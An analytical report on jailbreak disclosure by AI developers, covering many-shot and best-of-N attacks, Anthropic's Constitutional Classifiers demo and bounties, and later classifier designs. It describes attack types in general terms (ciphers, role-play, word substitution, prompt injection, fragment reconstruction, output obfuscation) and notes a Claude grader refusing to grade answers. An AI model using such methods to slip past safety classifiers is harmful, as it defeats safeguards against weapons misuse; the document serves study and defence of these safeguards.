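The argument that others were likely to rediscover the attack was a good one in April 2024. Researchers already knew short versions of it, and context windows were growing. Anil and colleagues later cited two groups that had scaled up ordinary in-context learning to many examples at about the same time. They also cited a 2023 theoretical result that, under certain assumptions about how models learn from prompts, some sufficiently long prompt can elicit any behaviour a model is capable of.

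More people are likely to look for jailbreaks in a more capable model, so someone should rediscover an equally simple attack sooner. But publication gives the method to everyone, including people who would never have found it themselves. The rediscovery argument also fails for a technique that took months of specialised work, unless there are signs that somebody else is close to finding it.

Anthropic did not think that current models posed truly catastrophic risks, but it warned that future ones might. It wanted developers to work on jailbreaks before that happened. In the first version of the paper, Anil and colleagues wrote that models were little used in defence, healthcare and civil infrastructure, but that this use was likely to grow rapidly. They judged that the benefits of disclosing new jailbreaks outweighed, at the time, the risk that people would adopt them widely.

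This reason to publish early weakens as models improve, and it depends on developers using the time well. The researchers conceded that a full fix might be impossible, in which case the method would still be public when more dangerous models arrived. Their results made this more worrying, because larger models were often more vulnerable to the attack.

By 2026, Anthropic could no longer offer that reassurance so easily. It had used Claude to find thousands of vulnerabilities in open-source software, and someone who jailbreaks a model with that ability could exploit such flaws instead of reporting them. For Fable 5, the company chose a wider safety margin and mandatory data retention. These precautions suggest that Anthropic now considers serious harm plausible enough to accept substantial drawbacks, though they don't prove that a jailbreak would lead to a catastrophe.

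The US government's export-control dispute with Anthropic in June 2026 is weaker evidence, because an official restriction may reflect politics as well as a judgement about danger. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogged about the dispute, linked to an Axios report that attributed the removal of Anthropic's models to personality clashes.

Without the fourth reason, the other three still support telling developers quickly and the public eventually, but they give much less support to publishing a complete method while the most capable models remain vulnerable. A developer could instead announce that a flaw exists, allow time for repairs and withhold the details an attacker would need.

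### Best-of-N jailbreaking and the release of its code

The researchers who developed best-of-N jailbreaking told other developers about the attack before publishing it in December 2024. They did so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that member AI companies use to share safety information. The lead authors worked outside Anthropic, but three Anthropic employees were co-authors and the company was a member of the Forum.

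In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that it had helped notify researchers at other firms about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published. It called these briefings preliminary and did not name the jailbreaks. They may have included many-shot jailbreaking, since the Forum was describing the previous year, but neither the Forum nor Anthropic has confirmed this in their accounts.

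This route suited the attack fairly well, because Hughes and colleagues had broken models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which all belonged to the Forum. But a warning sent only through the Forum would not have reached Gray Swan, a non-member whose model Cygnet they had also attacked. Cygnet combined circuit breaking with other defences that Gray Swan did not disclose, and the attack succeeded on 67% of requests after the researchers had tuned the model's standing instructions.

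The warning gave developers time to look for customers sending thousands of versions of the same request, or to add a classifier that checks the answers, since blocking a single prompt would not fix the flaw.

Unlike the many-shot team, the researchers then released their code so that others could measure the risk of misuse and design better defences. They also released recordings of the harmful requests they had used to test audio models. Anyone testing a defence against best-of-N can therefore run the same attack and compare the results, which makes it easier to check a developer's claim to have improved.

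The code also saves an attacker some work, though probably not much, because a competent programmer could write a version from the description. A working tool helps more if the attacker cannot program. The case for releasing the code is strongest when the attack is easy to rebuild but hard to measure consistently, as with best-of-N. It would be weaker for a complicated attack that works against the safeguards of a much more dangerous model.

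### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum dates from July 2023, the same month as the White House commitments. Its founders asked it to create secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. It announced a formal agreement, signed by all its member firms, in March 2025. Over the previous year, it had worked with the firms' experts and lawyers to decide what the firms could share and to establish legal protections.

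The Forum's members compete with each other, which created a problem for the lawyers. A detailed report about a jailbreak may reveal how a company's safeguards work, and antitrust law limits what competitors can agree between themselves. By June 2026, when its executive director, Meserole (2026), testified at a subcommittee hearing, the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

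The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Companies can share information about the people behind such attempts and the methods they use.
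- **Capabilities of concern**, which could cause large-scale harm. Examples include the ability to help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and to act autonomously.

The Forum describes the scope as narrow and focused on major risks to national security and public safety. A technique that gets a model to help with biological weapons would clearly qualify, but one that only makes it insult its user might not, even if the method could later prove more dangerous.

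The agreement is voluntary and, as announced, limits sharing to member firms. This leaves out companies such as DeepSeek, Mistral and X, all of which CERT/CC notified about the two industry-wide jailbreaks of 2025. A member that wants to warn the whole industry must therefore reach non-members another way.

The Frontier Model Forum has published little about how companies use the agreement. Its *Progress Update* from February 2026 reports that members had shared the kinds of information covered, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make models safer. The update is good evidence that members use the channel. However, it gives no number of reports, describes no individual case and identifies no resulting fix, so it does not show how quickly members warn each other or how often a warning leads to a fix.

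The members have also used the agreement to develop resources for handling biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, including guidance on how models should answer and datasets for testing them. The Forum plans to share some tools that are too sensitive to publish, and to try exchanging information with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of advanced models.

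According to *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post relaying an April 2026 Bloomberg story, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to train rival models on their models' answers. The companies have a strong commercial interest in preventing this, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how readily they would share an embarrassing jailbreak.

The Forum also distinguishes its work from incident reporting. In slides on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, it described incident reports as usually going from industry to an authority within a defined period after something has gone wrong. Developers can share information earlier, before anyone has used a flaw to cause harm. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) wrote that developers might also voluntarily tell governments about a new capability or early results from their own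 attacks on a model. It argued that companies need clearer legal protections and incentives before they will share such information more widely.

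## Running a public jailbreak challenge and reporting the result

On 3 February 2025, two months after the best-of-N attack became public, Anthropic put a version of Claude guarded by its Constitutional Classifiers online for a week and invited outsiders to jailbreak it. The classifiers check prompts and answers separately from the model that writes the answers. Anthropic promised to announce any successful attacks, so it committed to reporting the result before knowing it, whereas researchers had found the many-shot and best-of-N jailbreaks before deciding how to publish them.

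### From written rules to blocked answers

The classifiers start from a constitution, a plain-English list of subjects to block and subjects to allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes the one for chemical weapons. Its list of blocked subjects covers the steps from obtaining tightly controlled chemicals to spreading them as a weapon. The list of allowed subjects is much longer and includes the chemistry of baking, batteries and perfume, as well as crimes unrelated to chemical weapons, such as counterfeiting money. Other safeguards have to deal with those crimes, because this classifier is meant to block only chemical weapons content.

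The permitted half makes the classifier more secure as well as less likely to block harmless requests. A classifier trained on few harmless examples will flag a lot of harmless chemistry, and its developers then have to raise the score at which it blocks, which lets more attacks through. The researchers found that classifiers trained with examples from the permitted half were more than 40% more robust than those trained without them.

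To turn the rules into training data, the researchers did the following:

1. They had a helpful-only model write requests for every category in the constitution, and then harmful and harmless answers to each request. A second step removed any refusals that had slipped in.
2. They multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. For the first prototype, they also gave a model descriptions of known attacks and had it invent new ones.
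4. They added harmless prompts and answers collected from contractors, and fine-tuned Claude models on the whole labelled collection.

If a new kind of threat appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new data without waiting for real attackers to supply examples. The researchers also tried instructing an ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier, but it blocked fewer attacks, refused more harmless conversations and cost more to run.

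The finished system has an input classifier, which reads the prompt, and an output classifier, which reads only the answer. An attacker could get past the output classifier by having Claude encode its answer, so the researchers trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up a cipher or other private language, whatever the subject.

Claude's answers appear on the screen word by word, so the output classifier can't wait for the end. After each token it estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, and if the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer there. This complicates the training, because each example has only one label, for the answer as a whole. Let *s*ₜ be the classifier's score after token *t*. In use, the highest score so far decides everything, since a stopped answer stays stopped. But if the researchers trained on the highest score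 alone, only one token in each answer would teach the classifier anything, and the training could become unstable. They used a blend:

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,s_t + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} s_\tau$$

The weight *ω* starts at 0, so at first every token counts. It rises to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training, and after that the classifier trains on the task it will perform.

Anthropic tested the classifiers in three ways. The basic facts, from Sharma and colleagues and from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post in which the company announced the work and later the results of the demo, are these:

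| | Private test | Automated test | Public demo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic tested | Prototype covering CBRN weapons | Improved version covering chemical weapons | Version covering chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 active participants | 10,000 synthetic prompts | 339 participants |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours in two months | Not applicable | About 3,700 hours in a week |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 10 | 8 |
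| Universal jailbreaks | None | None | One |

In a 2026 summary, Anthropic mentioned a bug bounty programme in which participants found one universal jailbreak. This was the public demo. Participants in the earlier private bounty had found none.

### The private test of the prototype

Anthropic ran the private test with HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. About 800 people applied. Anthropic invited 405, most of them after Claude 3 Opus had scored their applications for effort, skill and ethics. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

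The participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about CBRN weapons. The researchers told them how the defence worked and offered up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of the questions Claude answered. They paid $95,000 in all.

The "over 3,000 hours" in the announcement is from the low end of a wide estimate. The researchers looked at when each participant sent queries and used a survey to convert this activity into hours. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warned that participants may have overstated their hours in the survey, which would make the whole estimate too high.

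To grade the answers, the researchers collected answers to the same questions from a helpful-only model and listed the key information in them. An AI grader then checked how much of this information a participant had extracted. A question counted as answered if the score was at least half the helpful-only model's average. None of the 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions, although nine met it on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report met the standard on more than five questions. The best participant reached six questions across all their reports.

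Many of these partial successes scored higher than they deserved. Some participants replaced the forbidden question with an innocent-sounding one about similar chemistry. Others got the model to write very long answers that happened to contain the right key words. The researchers read several high-scoring answers and found them much less useful to an attacker than the helpful-only model's. Their finding is plausible, but they were Anthropic staff judging failures of Anthropic's own product, and they conceded that the grading could err in both directions.

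One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a mistake in the software around the classifiers, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and they did not count it. That is reasonable in a test of the classifiers, but an attacker would still have got the answers. Many ordinary security bugs are also mistakes in implementing a sound design. The researchers disclosed the mistake in footnotes, but the announcement for the general public did not mention it.

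A bigger problem was that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A system that refused everything would withstand any attack, so the absence of a universal jailbreak is hard to interpret without the refusal rate. Anthropic reported this rate prominently enough in the paper, but in the post it wrote only that the prototype "refused too many harmless queries".

The researchers also replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. The prompts succeeded 16% of the time on the helpful-only model and 14% on the ordinary safety-trained Claude. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The success rate was low even without classifiers, partly because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past them. Safety training did surprisingly little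 against these particular prompts, and the classifiers provided most of the protection.

### The automated test of the improved version

For the improved version, the researchers built the classifiers on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, expanded the list of permitted subjects, adjusted the thresholds and restricted the constitution to chemical weapons. The new classifiers guarded the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

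The 10,000 test prompts combined published jailbreaks, techniques that Anthropic's staff had found in earlier prototypes, and changes such as translation and ciphers. The researchers removed any prompt that failed even on a helpful-only model. This selection favoured the attacks, 86% of which succeeded against Claude without classifiers and 4.4% with them. Anthropic's post gives these rates for all 10,000 prompts, while Sharma and colleagues report them for held-out attacks, a category of 5,681 prompts that used techniques absent from the training data. The difference matters somewhat, because a classifier should do better on techniques it was trained on.

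In this version, stopping an answer partway usually worked. When the researchers cut the blocked answers off where the output classifier would have stopped them, the text before the cutoff contained a harmful amount of information in only 1.17% of all attempts.

The system now inconvenienced users much less. In 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, which was not statistically significant. Running the system took 23.7% more computing. But chemists would notice the classifiers more than most people would. In a sample of 1,000 chemistry-related conversations, Claude alone refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. They also blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a collection of very difficult science questions that have nothing to do with weapons.

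A success rate of 4.4% sounds low, but attackers can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.044)^{50} \approx 0.89$$

The attempts are not independent, though. The 4.4% is an average over many techniques, and a classifier that blocks a technique once will probably block it again. In the extreme case, 4.4% of techniques would always work and the rest never would. Someone who picked one at random and repeated it 50 times would still have a 4.4% chance of success, compared with about 89% for someone who tried 50 different techniques. The chance might be higher for someone who learned from each refusal, and it would be lower if Anthropic suspended their account after twenty blocked prompts. A success here also means only one harmful answer to one question, which is much less than a universal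 jailbreak.

The synthetic prompts also weren't revised in response to refusals, so the automated test could not show how the new classifiers would hold up against people who adapt their prompts after a refusal.

### The public demo

The demo was open to anyone from 3 to 10 February. It had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons, and the challenge was to pass them all with a single jailbreak. The first question asked about safety precautions for working with a nerve agent. Simon Willison, a software developer, pasted it into the chat service of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model answered it and added a disclaimer. The answer to at least the first question was therefore available elsewhere, so the demo tested whether the classifiers could enforce a rule.

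To decide whether someone had passed a level, Anthropic had Claude compare their answer with one from an internal model without safeguards. If the two shared enough detail, the participant went on to the next question. Claude sometimes refused to grade harmful answers. Anthropic later found that this had happened with about 1% of submissions overall and 10% at the fourth level. Most affected participants ran the grader again, and the company says a corrected grader would have changed the outcome for only 0.26% of submissions. Anthropic also re-graded the work of the two participants who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

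VentureBeat reported that a bug in the interface on the first day let some participants move up through the levels without jailbreaking anything. They included Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker.

At first Anthropic offered no prize. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all* quoted a user who complained that the company was getting the community to do its work for no reward. On 5 February, two days into the demo, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It did not say whether complaints had prompted the change. The week's results are harder to interpret because attackers' incentives changed partway through.

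For five days nobody passed every level. The Decoder (2025) reported that Anthropic's Jan Leike announced the first complete pass on 9 February and said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. By the time the demo closed the next day, there were four complete passes, one of which used a jailbreak that Anthropic accepted as universal.

Five people achieved the four passes, because Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova worked as a team on the universal jailbreak. Valen Tagliabue was the first to pass all eight levels, and Andres Aldana also passed them all. Anthropic considered Hunter Senft-Grupp's jailbreak borderline universal. It needed substantial changes for some questions, and he had to supply parts of the answer to the last one.

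Anthropic and HackerOne agree on this classification but describe the passes by Tagliabue and Aldana differently. Anthropic wrote that their jailbreaks did not meet the contest's criteria for a universal one. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that they used several individual jailbreaks. HackerOne also described the $10,000 prize as a reward for passing the levels with different jailbreaks, whereas Anthropic had offered it for the first complete pass of any kind. This discrepancy did not affect the winners. Anthropic paid both advertised prizes and added money for the two people who had missed them, bringing the total from $30,000 to $55,000.

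Four broad types of method succeeded. Participants used ciphers and other encodings to get answers past the output classifier, even though the researchers had specifically trained the input classifier to block ciphers. They set up role-play scenarios, often in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model. They replaced the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. They also used prompt injection, which puts instructions in text that the model is supposed to treat as ordinary material.

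### What a complete pass cost

Anthropic counted more than 300,000 chat interactions and estimated about 3,700 hours of work. That averages roughly 75,000 chats and 925 hours for each of the four complete passes, or about 23 weeks of full-time work for one person. There was only one universal jailbreak, so the figures for it are the full totals.

These averages are rougher than they look. Leike had already quoted about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours on 9 February, when only one person had passed all the levels. Four days later, Anthropic gave nearly the same totals for all four passes. Either the last three passes took very little additional effort, or Anthropic had not updated the totals and the true averages are higher. The number of participants is also uncertain, because the 339 in Anthropic's chart is the number of users who passed the first level and seems to leave out people who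 tried but didn't pass it.

The more serious problem is that the 925-hour figure divides the work of hundreds of people, many of whom got nowhere, among the few who succeeded, so it doesn't measure how long a winner needed. A good attacker could be much faster. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further tests on a system of the same general design, with separate input and output classifiers, but trained on rules covering CBRN weapons as a whole. Participants found four jailbreaks that drew answers to all the target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and the finders said they had spent 27 hours on average. The classifiers, the model and the questions were all different, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the 27 hours is a better starting point for judging how long a skilled attacker would need.

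Comparing the demo with the private test doesn't show how much security Anthropic gave up to make the classifiers practical, because the tests differed in several ways. People spent more hours on the private test and found no universal jailbreak, which may be due to the prototype's high refusal rate. But participants in the demo also had an automatic grader that told them at once whether an answer was good enough, while those in the private test mostly got feedback once and could then resubmit. The two tests also used different questions.

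### Whether only universal jailbreaks should count

On the day of the launch, Willison (2025) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers* that Anthropic's goal disappointed him. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps in the protection.

Sharma and colleagues paid for partial jailbreaks and showed in the paper how many questions each report had answered, so Anthropic did not conceal them. But the post that Willison quoted gave only the headline result, that nobody had got answers to all ten questions with one jailbreak. Someone who read only the post would not have learned that nine reports answered more than six questions at half the detail. The headline result also used a slightly different definition. It required answers to all ten questions, while the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of questions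 in a subject. If the threshold had been seven questions at half the detail, Anthropic would have had to report nine successes.

The company's reason for focusing on universal jailbreaks is that it worries most about people who are not experts. Such a person can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one and needs help with nearly every stage of making a weapon. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model in which a project has *N* steps and all of them must succeed. With an unguarded AI model, each step succeeds 95% of the time. With the guarded one, the attacker gets a detailed answer 60% of the time, and the step then succeeds with a probability of 95%. The other 40% of the time he gets a partial answer, and the step succeeds with a probability of 50%. On average, a step therefore succeeds with a probability of

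$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

The gap between 95% and 77% is modest for one step, but it compounds. Over 50 steps, the chance of success is about 7.7% with the unguarded model and about two in a million with the guarded one, a roughly 36,000-fold reduction. Sharma and colleagues simulated this process and found a median reduction of 100,000-fold, which they described as an illustration, not an estimate of real risk.

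The result depends heavily on the number of steps. Over five steps, the chance of success falls only from 77% to 27%. For a trained chemist who is stuck on a single step, it falls from 95% to 77%, which is hardly any protection. The calculation also treats a bad answer as final, although an attacker can recover by asking again. So Anthropic's argument works for a beginner attempting something long and complicated, but Willison's worry applies to anyone who needs less help.

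The demo exposed another weakness in the criterion. Tagliabue and Aldana got detailed answers to all eight questions without a universal jailbreak. It makes no difference to someone who wants the information whether they needed one jailbreak or several. A universal jailbreak is more dangerous mainly because others can copy it and use it on new questions. That justifies paying more for one, as Anthropic did, but the other complete passes should still count as breaches of the safeguards. To its credit, Anthropic reported all four complete passes.

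Anthropic later moved some way towards Willison's position. Cunningham and colleagues recorded "high-risk vulnerabilities", defined as attacks that get a model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They counted 13 in their tests of the design with separate input and output classifiers, including the four that got answers to every question, so reporting only those four would have left out most of the serious attacks. But an attack that gets very good answers to only three questions still falls below the threshold, and those answers could be all a specialist needs.

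### How much a week of attacks can establish

The demo proved that the classifiers can fail, since a single success is enough to show this. It also helped Anthropic learn how they fail, because the winners had to beat both classifiers as well as Claude's own training, and their jailbreaks were examples that Anthropic's synthetic data had not supplied. The demo also tested Anthropic's claims in public. If the company had run only the private and automated tests, it would have had no universal jailbreak to report.

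Even if nobody had broken the classifiers that week, the demo would not have shown that they were safe. If Anthropic had closed it after five days, it would have announced that 339 people had tried and failed to break the same classifiers that were later broken. How long a defence appears to last also depends on who is attacking it. In later work by Cunningham and colleagues, bounty participants failed to find a universal jailbreak in a newer system, but experts outside the bounty then found some with considerable effort and automated tools.

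The prize was small as well. A team that could sell access to a working jailbreak, or wanted to use it, might invest much more than $20,000 would justify. A participant who found a strong technique could also keep it secret. Sharma and colleagues raised a similar problem with the private test, in which they paid participants as soon as the answers they obtained reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, so participants had less reason to look for anything better.

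In other ways Anthropic made the demo easier than a real attack. Participants learned from the automatic grader when they had extracted enough, while someone trying to make a chemical weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week to give participants a fixed target. In normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and retrain the system. Both differences are real, but they would hinder only some attackers. An experienced chemist can judge an answer without a grader, and Anthropic may not notice someone who develops a jailbreak slowly across several accounts.

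So the demo is best understood as a rough measurement of how much effort a jailbreak takes. Communications of the ACM quoted Mrinank Sharma, who led the team, as saying that no system is perfect and that the real question is how much effort a jailbreak requires, because enough effort deters a lot of people. Alex Robey, who studies jailbreaks at Carnegie Mellon University, told a reporter on the day of the launch that the method was "at the frontier of blocking harmful queries", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025). He may well have been right, but the classifiers were still broken within a week. The best available defence in early 2025 made jailbreaks difficult for most people but did not stop the most capable people.

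### What Anthropic published and what it kept back

Anthropic published the results on 13 February, three days after the demo closed, and added the winners' names on 18 February. It reported the number of complete passes, the types of method that had worked, the faults in the grader and the reasons for its classification. Sharma and colleagues had already published a paper detailed enough for another developer to build similar classifiers. It contains the full chemical-weapons constitution, the training method, the instructions for the graders and a list of practical tips.

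Anthropic also said it had left out certain details to keep the system secure. For the demo, it described the winning jailbreaks by type and did not print the prompts. This seems sensible, because other developers could learn that ciphers and word substitution were weak points, while an attacker still had to find a version that worked. But outsiders could not examine the jailbreaks, so they had to trust Anthropic's account of which ones were universal. The "borderline" case in particular depends on how much the participant had to change between questions, which only Anthropic and HackerOne could judge.

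Anthropic also asked participants to follow its responsible disclosure policy. Its later bounties came with stricter terms about what finders may reveal.

Unlike an ordinary security advisory, the report does not include a fix. Anthropic wrote that it would use the findings in future versions, but it gave no date and did not say that it had fixed the weakness behind the universal jailbreak. This omission would be serious for a product in daily use, but it did little harm here because Anthropic was testing the classifiers before putting them into production, and no customer depended on them yet.

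## Paying for private reports and limiting what finders may publish

The February 2025 demo was open to anyone but lasted only a week. Before and after it, Anthropic paid for jailbreaks through private bounty programmes on HackerOne that people had to apply to join. The top reward has risen from $15,000 in 2024 to $35,000. To join the current programme, finders must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). In July 2026 Anthropic opened another programme, for cyber jailbreaks, with almost opposite terms.

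### How the private bounties developed

By August 2024 Anthropic already had an invite-only bounty for safety problems in its released models. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced a test of safeguards the company had not yet deployed, with up to $15,000 for a novel universal jailbreak in a high-risk field such as CBRN weapons or cybersecurity. A jailbreak would count as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of harmful questions. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) linked the programme to the White House commitments, in which Anthropic and other companies had promised to make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic's announcement did not mention what finders could publish.

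This programme led to the private test of the first Constitutional Classifiers, which covered only questions about CBRN weapons. Anthropic's payments came to about $20 an hour, based on its central estimate of the hours worked. That is poor pay for skilled security work, and participants who found nothing useful were not paid.

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal CBRN jailbreak of an updated system guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It invited people from the earlier programme, took new applications, and decided which jailbreaks qualified. The company was preparing for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections that its Responsible Scaling Policy requires for more dangerous models. The test ended on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new invite-only programme covering Claude Opus 4. This announcement didn't mention publication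 either.

Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic later raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions, and added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least 75% of the detail an unguarded model would give. The bonus gave participants a reason to seek more than half of that detail, which the first private test had done little to encourage.

### The two current programmes

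Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated 16 March, sets out the standing programme's terms. The questions participants must get answered are all biological, so a jailbreak that helps only with chemical weapons can't earn this bounty, even though people often call it a CBRN programme.

When Anthropic announced the cyber programme, it invited security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 for review but gave no terms on pay or publication. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. Their account is plausible because Anthropic has very similar rules for ordinary software bugs in its own products. But it is second-hand,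 so the details on entry, pay and publication in the right-hand column below are less certain than those on the left.

| | Biological jailbreaks | Cyber jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Anyone |
| What Anthropic wants | Universal jailbreaks that get past its Constitutional Classifiers | Possible cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 |
| Pay | Up to $35,000 | None |
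| Who judges | Anthropic, using an internal rubric | Anthropic |
| NDA | Required | Not required |
| What finders may publish | That the programme exists and that they take part; anything else needs permission | Their findings, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |
| Reports to other vendors | Only with permission | Allowed |

The biological programme's NDA covers jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed. Participants also may not disclose the questions, the classifiers, the models or the other participants, and the terms make no exception for findings that Anthropic declines to pay for. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever participants submit indefinitely.

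In return, participants get the chance of a reward, free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest model and its live classifiers, and explicit permission to attack them. A customer who tried the same attacks from an ordinary account could be breaking the usage policy.

The pay is not generous by industry standards. OpenAI (2026) raised the reward in its own private biological programme from $25,000 to $50,000 on 9 July. Higher pay may persuade some researchers to accept an NDA, but it won't attract those who mainly want to publish. The cyber programme, by contrast, lets finders build a reputation but pays professionals nothing for weeks of work.

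### What government testers found

Anthropic has itself published some results of private testing. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) describes about a year of work with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Both attacked several versions of the Constitutional Classifiers, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

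Anthropic gave these testers far more help than it gave bounty participants. They received early versions of the classifiers, design documents, a record of known weaknesses, and models with every level of protection from none to full. A tester could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to one safeguard at a time. The testers could also see the classifiers' scores, which showed whether a failed attempt had come close.

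With this access, they found several kinds of weakness:

- False annotations in a prompt could get it past early classifiers entirely. Anthropic fixed this.
- A universal jailbreak hid harmful conversations in an encoding the classifiers didn't detect. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response, because blocking one encoding would have left similar ones open.
- Ciphers and character substitutions disguised harmful requests, and Anthropic improved its detection of them.
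- Other universal jailbreaks broke harmful text into pieces that looked harmless.
- The testers built an automated system that took a weak jailbreak and improved it step by step until it was universal.

Anthropic disclosed the last problem, a universal jailbreak, without claiming to have fixed it. It said it was using the result to improve its safeguards. It withheld the prompts, and the general description gave an attacker little to work with.

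Other developers can use the account to check their own classifiers for the same kinds of weakness. Customers learn less from it. Anthropic reported that testers had found vulnerabilities before and after deployment, but not which ones, when, or how long each repair took. Outsiders cannot tell whether the classifiers guarding a public model were open to a universal jailbreak, or for how long.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

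In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described two weaknesses in the first generation of classifiers, which checked prompts and answers separately. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and has the model put them together. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, for example by giving dangerous substances innocent names. A classifier that checks only the answer may then be unable to identify its subject.

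These attacks also make the model less capable. Without them, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science problems. One attack lowered its score to 32.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but another lowered it only to 49%. The researchers worried that attackers could find versions that lower performance even less, which is reasonable given how much these two attacks differed.

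The researchers' main fix was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. If the prompt sets up a code, the classifier can use it to interpret the answer. This classifier used 50% more compute than the separate classifiers, so the researchers looked for a more efficient way to do the same job.

The final system starts with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model as it writes. The model has already produced these numbers, so the probe costs almost nothing. If its score is high enough, the system calls in a separate classifier and combines their scores:

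$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In a month of trials on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of it to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so together they caught more attacks than either did alone.

Bounty participants attacked four designs in turn. As before, a high-risk vulnerability meant sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions:

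| Design | Queries sent by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final system with linear probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The tests of the first design probably include the May 2025 bounty, since both used separate classifiers to guard Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The only complete attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find, while the four on the first design took an average of 27 hours.

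The researchers called the final system the most robust they had tested, with about 0.5 vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries compared with 1.9 for the first design. But these rates are based on very few vulnerabilities. If vulnerabilities turned up at random and the final system were no better than the one before it, testers would have found one or none in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time. If it were no better than the first design, the chance would be about 12%. The results suggest progress since the first design, but they don't show whether the last change made the system safer.

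Anthropic also changed the contest for the last two designs, replacing four of the eight questions and reducing the rewards for attacks that answered only some of the questions. The smaller rewards may have discouraged people from submitting partial successes, which would make the newer designs look safer. Anthropic also gave testers sample questions and grading rubrics, which should have helped them and made the designs look weaker. These effects may cancel out, but the published figures don't show whether they do.

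The final system was new when Anthropic published these results, and its testers had spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it. The bounty had produced no complete attack on the previous design either, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks in it. Cunningham and colleagues thanked CAISI, AISI and FAR.AI for testing "various versions" of the system, but did not say whether any of them had attacked the final one.

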